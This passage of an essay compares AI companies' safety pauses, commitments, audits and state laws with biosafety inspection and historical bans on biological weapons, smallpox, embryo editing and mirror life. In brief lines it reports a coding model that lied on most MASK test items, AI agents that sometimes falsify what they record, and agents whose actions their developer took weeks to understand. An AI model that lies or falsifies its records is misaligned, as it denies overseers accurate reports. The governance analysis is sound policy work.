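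CyberScoop and some other outlets described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. Anthropic's hold on general releases is a separate measure with no fixed length, and it had already delayed some launches. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

Few of these stops came from the rules that the companies had spent three years revising. OpenAI's August stop was partly the result of a capability threshold, but its September stop followed an incident. Anthropic's delay went beyond what its policy required and came nine months after the company removed its promise to pause. A company can therefore stop without having promised to, but outsiders cannot count on it. Each company also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for ending a stop, except where the condition is a date.

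### How much time the stops bought

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic makes up most of the six weeks because its other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the next training run may start from a better position.

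The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses the time well, for example by improving security for the weights, which would protect every later model. The forecast measures only how much later the danger arrives, not how well prepared people will be.

The same forecasters expect the 14-day wait to do more. If Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, they expect it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

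Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, which is an upper limit on the delay because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

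Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to slow down. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but he prefers to block the training or use of new models until the safeguards are ready, because this rewards companies for building safer systems. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power. The six-week delay gives Lifland's view some support, since it shows how little time a company gains by stopping one training run while the rest of its research continues.

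### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on who would take its place. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if any of its competitors does. Pausing alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

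This calculation assumes that the company is certain to be first if it continues. If it had only a one in three chance of being first, continuing would give about a 67% chance of a good outcome, and stopping would lower that chance by about 7 percentage points instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that stopping does not affect anyone else. Suppose, again for illustration, that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. The company that is sure to be first should then stop only if it has more than a two in three chance of bringing about that slowdown. For the company with a one in three chance of being first, a chance of about 22% would be enough.

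The argument's strength therefore depends on whether other companies follow. Williams and Freund believe a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. Amodei makes a related claim about smaller steps. He says job candidates often choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and rivals become much more interested in that practice once a few candidates tell them so. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his claim, but a company gives up far less by adopting a framework than by pausing for a long time.

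Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay. This is encouraging, but one rise in the share price is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had also paused training twice, for about three and a half weeks in total, so Anthropic was giving up less of its competitive position than if OpenAI had not paused.

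The 80% and 60% are also a company's own estimates. Scientists at Asilomar tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky, and executives at several AI companies may be making the same mistake. If each believes the others would handle the technology worse, each has a reason to continue, even though they cannot all be right. If a company is no safer than its rivals, stopping does not lower the chance of a good outcome in this calculation, because that chance is 60% whichever company develops the technology first.

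Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Short of stopping, he proposes speed limits that would slow every American developer at once, which would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down first. Even Lifland, who favours an early pause, would resume development if talks with China failed and China seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible without losing.

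## Who checks, what they find and what follows

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed their safety rules. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, must report accidents, admit government inspectors and face penalties. These requirements depend on one another, because inspectors can act only on what they find or hear about, and penalties deter only people who expect to be caught.

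### Registration and inspection

A laboratory that wants to work with select agents must first apply to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run. The application lists the agents, the planned work, the rooms and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks those people's records, and inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate. The laboratory must normally renew its registration every three years. It also needs approval to add an agent or ship one elsewhere.

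At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had permission to handle select agents. The FBI's checks excluded 18 people that year, mostly for being in the country unlawfully or for serious criminal convictions.

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Its inspectors may arrive unannounced. If they find serious problems, the organisation can agree to a corrective action plan, which the programme monitors. Otherwise, the organisation has 30 days to fix the problems or face the suspension or loss of its registration. Without a registration, it cannot legally keep the agents. The programme can also refer a case to other officials for a possible fine, or notify the FBI if it suspects a crime.

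Severe penalties are rare. In 2024 one organisation began a corrective action plan and another was referred for a possible fine because of poor inventory and other records. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It sent the FBI 14 notifications, nine of them about missing material.

The programme takes these low numbers as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. They probably do, but the same numbers would result if inspectors were lenient or overlooked problems. A better measure is how often inspectors find a violation so serious that the laboratory must act at once. The Federal Select Agent Program issued ten such findings to four organisations in 2024, and reports that it issued two to two organisations in 2025.

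That drop is too small to show that laboratories became safer, and there were also fewer inspections. The programme completed 164 inspection reports in 2025. Allowing for reports that carried over from one year to the next, this implies about 169 inspections, 14% fewer than in 2024. Inspection needs continuous funding, even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a lapse in government funding that autumn limited the programme's work for 43 days and delayed 19 of the reports.

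### Laboratories outside the register

The programme covers only laboratories that hold listed agents, so a high-containment (BSL-3) laboratory that works only with unlisted pathogens does not have to register. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories. Nobody therefore knew how many there were or what risk they posed together.

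Even laboratories at the highest biosafety level, BSL-4, have been hard to count. Garbuglia and colleagues point out that GAO counted five in the United States in 2008, while two other sources from about that time listed 11 and 12. Most of the gap arises because the two longer lists included laboratories that were under construction or of uncertain status. Without those, both lists shrink to seven.

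GAO's auditors also checked perimeter security at those five laboratories. Two lacked most of the protections on the auditors' list. Both still met the select agent rules, which did not require any particular fences, cameras or guards, so an inspector checking only for compliance would have passed them.

The worldwide figures are even less certain. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one survey that found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34. Another project counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories, and the World Health Organization counted 43. Of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 had no biosafety regulations, legislation or compulsory training. An international standard for managing biological risks exists, but few laboratories use it, and many countries license laboratories without it. Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international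 body to audit laboratories.

The institutional biosafety committee is the nearest check on most American biological research outside the select agent rules. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA require an institution that receives NIH money for such research to have a committee of at least five people. The committee reviews experiments, many of them before they start, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH. Its members know the building and the people, which helps them notice problems, but most are judging their own employer's work. A private company without NIH money does not need to have a committee.

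### Four violations

Early in 1977, less than a year after NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them. They were trying to copy the rat insulin gene and used a plasmid called pBR322 as the vector, the piece of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. The researchers stopped when they learned this. They later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified vector.

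NIH had no inspectors to discover the breach. The public learned of it that September from a report in *Science* by the journalist Nicholas Wade. A Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November, but they kept their funding. The breach was probably harmless, since NIH certified the same vector a few months after they used it. But it showed that a leading laboratory racing to clone a valuable gene could overlook a basic requirement.

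Martin Cline's violation was more serious because it involved patients. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat an inherited blood disease by putting new genes into patients' bone marrow cells. His university's ethics committee had been considering the proposal for more than a year. In July 1980, without its approval, he used recombinant DNA to treat one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. The committee rejected his proposal the same month.

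The *Los Angeles Times* first reported the treatment that October. NIH investigated and concluded in 1981 that Cline had broken both its rules on human subjects and its recombinant DNA guidelines. He resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal grants, and for three years NIH attached its findings to any new application he made. The treatment helped neither patient, and it does not seem to have harmed them. Cline had gone abroad to do what his own university had not allowed, but NIH could still punish him because he depended on its money.

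The law required Texas A&M University to immediately report the 2006 brucellosis infection described earlier, but the university hid it for 14 months. It reported the infection in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, had asked for its records. The CDC then suspended all the university's select agent research for months, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. This response was far stronger than any in the 2024 figures, but it began with the campaign group's request.

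The most recent of the four cases concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that held the NIH grant for coronavirus research and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its fifth annual report was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. The report described mice that became sicker with an altered virus than with the original. NIH said EcoHealth should have told it about such results immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the relevant data earlier, and that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the report on time.

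In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not followed up on the missing report for nearly two years. The department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the report was originally due, the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from receiving federal money for five years.

Routine inspection uncovered none of these violations. Journalists exposed two and a campaign group exposed one. NIH pursued EcoHealth when Congress and the press were already asking about Wuhan. The penalties were unpredictable. EcoHealth lost all its federal funding over problems with its reports and records, but the San Francisco team lost no funding after doing a forbidden experiment. Political attention probably explains more of that difference than the danger of the work does.

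### Scoring AI companies on their promises

Nobody inspects AI companies as the select agent programme inspects laboratories, so outsiders have had to judge them mainly by what they publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration, mostly in 2023. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and rewarding people who report flaws.

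The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, largely because the promises were vague, and the whole team settled those cases.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. Protection of model weights had the worst result, an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its own scores rule this out, because no company scored above two thirds and so the average could not exceed 21%.)

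These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The companies had also mostly not promised to publish such evidence. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they didn't produce any such content. Wang and colleagues conclude that future promises should be specific and should require companies to publish evidence that others can check.

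The companies made their next major promises, which were more specific, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

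The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 as having published a framework by late 2025. Of the other eight, IBM and Samsung had each published something related, while Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework by mid-2026.

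A company can also publish a framework without meeting a high standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

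Oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a senior risk officer. Many of the frameworks used the wording "may consider" for steps such as pausing development, which would leave an inspector with nothing to enforce because a company cannot break such a promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers actual practice as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, on which 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D:

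| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored a C+, and the last three failed. Each of the nine got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where the best grade was a D+.

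The institute is a campaigning organisation, and some of its indicators reflect this. One is whether a company endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. The reviewers could also weigh the indicators as they liked. The ranking is still believable, because Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic at or near the top using different methods. The absolute grades mean less. Anthropic scored 80% in one study and 34% in another because the first gave credit for minimal steps and the second compared it with nuclear power.

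The institute acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. The companies also disclose too little about how they protect their model weights for the institute, or any outsider with only public documents, to assess that protection. This makes their promise to protect the weights, which matters most for preventing theft, the hardest to check.

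### Alleged breaches

Some disputes concern a particular rule and a particular model. Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project. The clearest involves xAI. In August 2025, xAI said in its framework that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

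OpenAI's case is more debatable. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not shown it had them. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous and required the safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

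Both companies interpreted their own rules in their own favour, and nobody had the authority to overrule them before release. A biosafety committee may be too close to the researchers it supervises, but it can refuse permission. xAI's breach was easier to establish because its rule included a number. Outsiders could compare 71.9% with 50% without access to the company, whereas the argument over OpenAI's wording may never be settled.

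### State laws

By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. American states had started to build one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the law extends whistleblower protections.

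The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft set it at $10 million. Legislators also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This is weaker than the rule in biology, where laboratories must report even harmless releases. Such reports are the easiest way to find a weak barrier before it causes a disaster.

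A company can also limit what the law holds it to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it sets out tiers of risk without binding safeguards. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic can weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

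New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, explains that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident and that a new state office will be able to write detailed rules. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

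A shorter deadline helps only once a company knows that something has gone wrong, so it would have done little to reduce the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing.

Illinois comes closer to inspection with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028, and several generations of models will probably appear before the first auditor reports.

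### The White House accord and the California suit

The federal government has arranged for earlier audits without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

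Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. Those standards matter because an auditor who checks a company against its own rules can find that it followed them perfectly and still learn little about whether its models are safe.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial. The case could reveal a good deal, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that no voluntary index could obtain. But it could take years, and it began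 only after the attack.

### Independence, access and sanctions

Neither field has fully independent inspectors. GAO found in 2017 that the select agent programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, because the two agencies that run it, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, also run laboratories. The agencies have reduced the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. The conflict is more direct in AI, where the company usually chooses the outside tester and often pays it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of safety tests at any of the nine companies. The accord may widen the use of outside auditors without changing who pays them.

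Companies in other industries also pay their auditors, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A company that dislikes its auditor can hire another, but it can't loosen the accounting rules.

The gap in access is wider. A select agent inspector has a legal right to enter the laboratory, read its records and compare its freezers with its inventory. The METR and Redwood Research investigators saw what OpenAI had agreed to show them, about one week in July. The timing also differs. A laboratory has to pass an inspection before it receives any select agents, whereas OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing its models only after its own staff had used them broadly for a period.

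Inspectors of AI companies could in principle see much more than biologists can. An AI company can record nearly everything its agents do and search the records later, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, whereas a laboratory cannot replay a spill from last year. An inspector with a legal right to these records could look for near misses that nobody had reported. This would not work perfectly, because agents sometimes falsify what they record, but the select agent programme has nothing like it.

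Insiders are another source of information, but neither field uses them much. The confidential hotlines for select agents have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Of the nine AI companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's reviewers thought several companies' treatment of critics did not match their stated policies.

Sanctions differ most in what they can stop. The select agent programme can halt the work itself, as it did at Texas A&M, and a university that loses federal funding under the 2026 research policy could lose whole departments. The AI laws rely mainly on fines. Texas A&M paid $1 million for hiding an infection, and SB 53 sets the same sum as its maximum per violation for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, and at that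 rate it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit like California's, may deter a company more than the fine.

The federal government has shown that it can stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and it later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. It used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals. A laboratory that loses its registration can read the regulations to find out what it must fix, but Anthropic had no comparable safety standard from which to learn in advance what would get a model suspended.

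## How bans on developing a technology have held

A ban removes the need to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but someone still has to find out whether the forbidden work is going on. Four bans in biology concern biological weapons, the smallpox virus, the editing of heritable human genes, and mirror organisms. They can be judged by the same standard as containment, which is whether the work leaked to places the ban did not reach, whether the rule loosened, and whether people complied.

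### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. It now has 189 members, according to the UN disarmament office's guide, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Whether an activity is banned depends on its purpose. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the same equipment works for both.

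The treaty has no inspectors to tell the difference. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's documents.

The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites and says that real civilian work never made up much more than 15% of their activity.

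Estimates of the programme's peak size vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people. Davis gives at least 50,000, plus about 15,000 in military laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put the total at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. His figure includes about 10,000 people at the agriculture ministry who worked on weapons against crops and livestock.

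Estimates of output differ even more, but the lowest still amounts to a huge violation. According to the same article, by 1987 the complex could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, or about ten tonnes a year. Davis puts the capacity at hundreds of tonnes for each of at least nine sites. He also reports that missile warheads carrying plague were available before 1985.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

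Some of the demand came from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, knew the country's biology had fallen far behind the West's, and he saw weapons as the way to get money for it. He supposedly said nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but one weapon would get full support. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he interviewed agreed Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate. Some defence officials thought the Soviet Union didn't need biological weapons, given its growing nuclear arsenal.

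President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and journalists watched the disposal of its weapons. The KGB nevertheless told Soviet weapons scientists, at compulsory briefings, that the Americans were still making them. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the truth, but others had no good way to check. The lack of inspections therefore made cheating easier and let its supporters present it as self-defence.

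Western governments made the opposite mistake. According to Davis, they closed intelligence desks and lost their specialists after the treaty was signed, and technical experts did not persuade them that the Soviet programme was real until 1989–1991.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

They had had a strong clue ten years earlier, when an anthrax epidemic broke out in April and May 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a military laboratory in the city. Alibek later told PBS Frontline that workers at the laboratory had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

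The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Manheim and Lewis list more than 100 deaths, though later investigators could document only 66. The case is an example of how hiding work can make it more dangerous.

Proof came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak, and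 bad meat would not produce that pattern.

Two defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, reached Britain in 1989, and British and American experts made a first secret visit to Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek followed in 1992. That April, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered its end. Senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying it was purely defensive, and outsiders have never been able to inspect the military laboratories.

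The Soviet Union, a depositary of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it for the first 17 years it was in force. It is hard to credit the treaty with American disarmament, since Nixon ended the American programme before the treaty existed. The treaty did hamper the Soviet programme, which had to be more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. Very few officers could know about the weapons, and the government couldn't use them to deter an enemy while denying that it had them.

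### What inspection could and could not do

Iraq is an example of a ban backed by inspections. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until 1991, the year it lost the Gulf War and had to admit UN inspectors. By then it had made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and, by its own account, had readied 25 missiles with biological warheads. The inspectors had unusually strong powers, but Iraq concealed the weapons programme from them until 1995.

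In 1999 Davis wrote that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up its weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its weapons soon after the Gulf War. The inspectors had been slow to find the programme and then could not establish that it had ended. They still achieved far more than the convention alone, because they found and destroyed Iraq's main production plant.

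Some states are still suspected of violating the convention. The US State Department assessed in 2025 that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The same assessment raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China, The Washington Times (2025) reported. These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and the convention has no neutral body that could test them.

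Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add a way to verify compliance. Talks on a verification agreement failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the issue stayed deadlocked for 21 years. By August 2026, a working group set up in 2022 had marked 93.5% of its draft report as agreed or close to it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group had five working days left, in December. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the group agreed on its report, inspectors would not follow soon, because delegates were still settling what future talks on verification might cover.

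### Smallpox: two repositories and a moving deadline

About 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. After the virus's fatal escape in Birmingham in 1978, more of them gave up or destroyed their stocks. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and by 1984 only two official repositories remained, at the CDC in Atlanta and in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

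WHO must approve any research with the live virus, and only these two sites may do it. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and nobody may try to make the whole virus from scratch. WHO sends teams to check safety at both sites, usually every two years. It has no power to search anywhere else, and it relies on national governments to enforce its rules.

The repositories were supposed to be temporary. In 1996 WHO's member states set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying the remaining smallpox virus. In 1999 they postponed this to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they let the repositories keep the virus without setting a new date. Later meetings have repeatedly confirmed the goal of destroying it but put off the decision.

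Judged by its deadline, this ban has loosened a great deal. It loosened because Alibek's account of Soviet smallpox weapons made people worry about secret stocks, and because supporters of keeping the virus wanted it for developing drugs and better vaccines, not because smallpox had come to look less dangerous. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, after researchers tested it against the live virus. Opponents say this work is largely complete and that each new project becomes a reason for another delay.

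Compliance with the limits on holding smallpox has been worse than the small number of official sites suggests. The vials found on the NIH campus in 2014 had sat unnoticed outside the two official repositories for decades. The Soviet breach was deliberate. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, but its military later classed smallpox as a strategic weapon for attacking cities. Vector, now one of the two repositories, belonged to the Soviet weapons programme and studied how to use the virus as a weapon.

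Destroying the smallpox stocks would no longer prevent people from obtaining the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team published a method for building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA bought by post, at a cost of about $100,000. Scientists had published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, so a skilled team could probably build that virus the same way. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for recreating eradicated agents, but that would not stop someone who wants smallpox as a weapon and has other funding.

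Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. Almost no laboratory has much reason to want the virus, because smallpox vaccines contain a different, milder virus and researchers can answer many questions with related animal viruses.

### Heritable gene editing: one known breach

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting person, who can pass the changes on. Rules against this vary by country. A 1997 European treaty forbids it in about 30 countries. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials. A UNESCO panel called for a halt in October 2015 (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). That December, an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

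Professional opinion then softened. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, later cited the committee's report in his defence, although his experiment did not meet its conditions.

In November 2018 a journalist found the registration of He Jiankui's trial, and He then announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical need was weak, because fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third child from the trial was born in 2019.

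China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics approval, and several foreign scientists had known about his plans without stopping him or reporting him publicly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan (about $430,000), and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. China then changed its criminal law so that anyone who implants an edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

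In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide pause on "all clinical uses of human germline editing" (quoted in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). One of them was Paul Berg, who had organised the recombinant DNA moratorium. Each country would stop for perhaps five years, rather than permanently, and could then allow particular uses after public debate. No such agreement came into force.

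No further births of edited children had become public by the end of 2025, although scientists and start-ups had continued to pursue embryo editing. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans to implant edited embryos, first to protect against HIV and then to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he reported no pregnancy. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has since proposed editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease. In 2025 several American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had about $30 million and reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Three scientific and industry bodies responded by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

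This is a better record than the critics of 2018 expected. The ban failed to stop a determined scientist with a small team, but his punishment gave others in China a strong reason not to copy him. The start-ups pose a different problem, because their investors expect a return and can pay for work in a country with weaker rules. Parents who want to avoid a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead, which limits the medical demand for editing. Screening can't give a child traits that neither parent carries, so it does much less to reduce demand for enhancement.

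### Mirror life: a ban before the technology

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might not work on it, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread without the usual limits on bacteria.

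In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had once hoped to build mirror life themselves, warned against making mirror organisms. They called for prohibition in the strict sense, concluding that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" (quoted in ZME Science).

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree, and that a German government advisory committee supported the main findings. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, disagrees. He argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, that several common antibiotics should still work, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He may be right about treating patients, but nobody could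 give antibiotics to forests and wild animals. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, a ban will have given up little, because mirror bacteria have few known uses.

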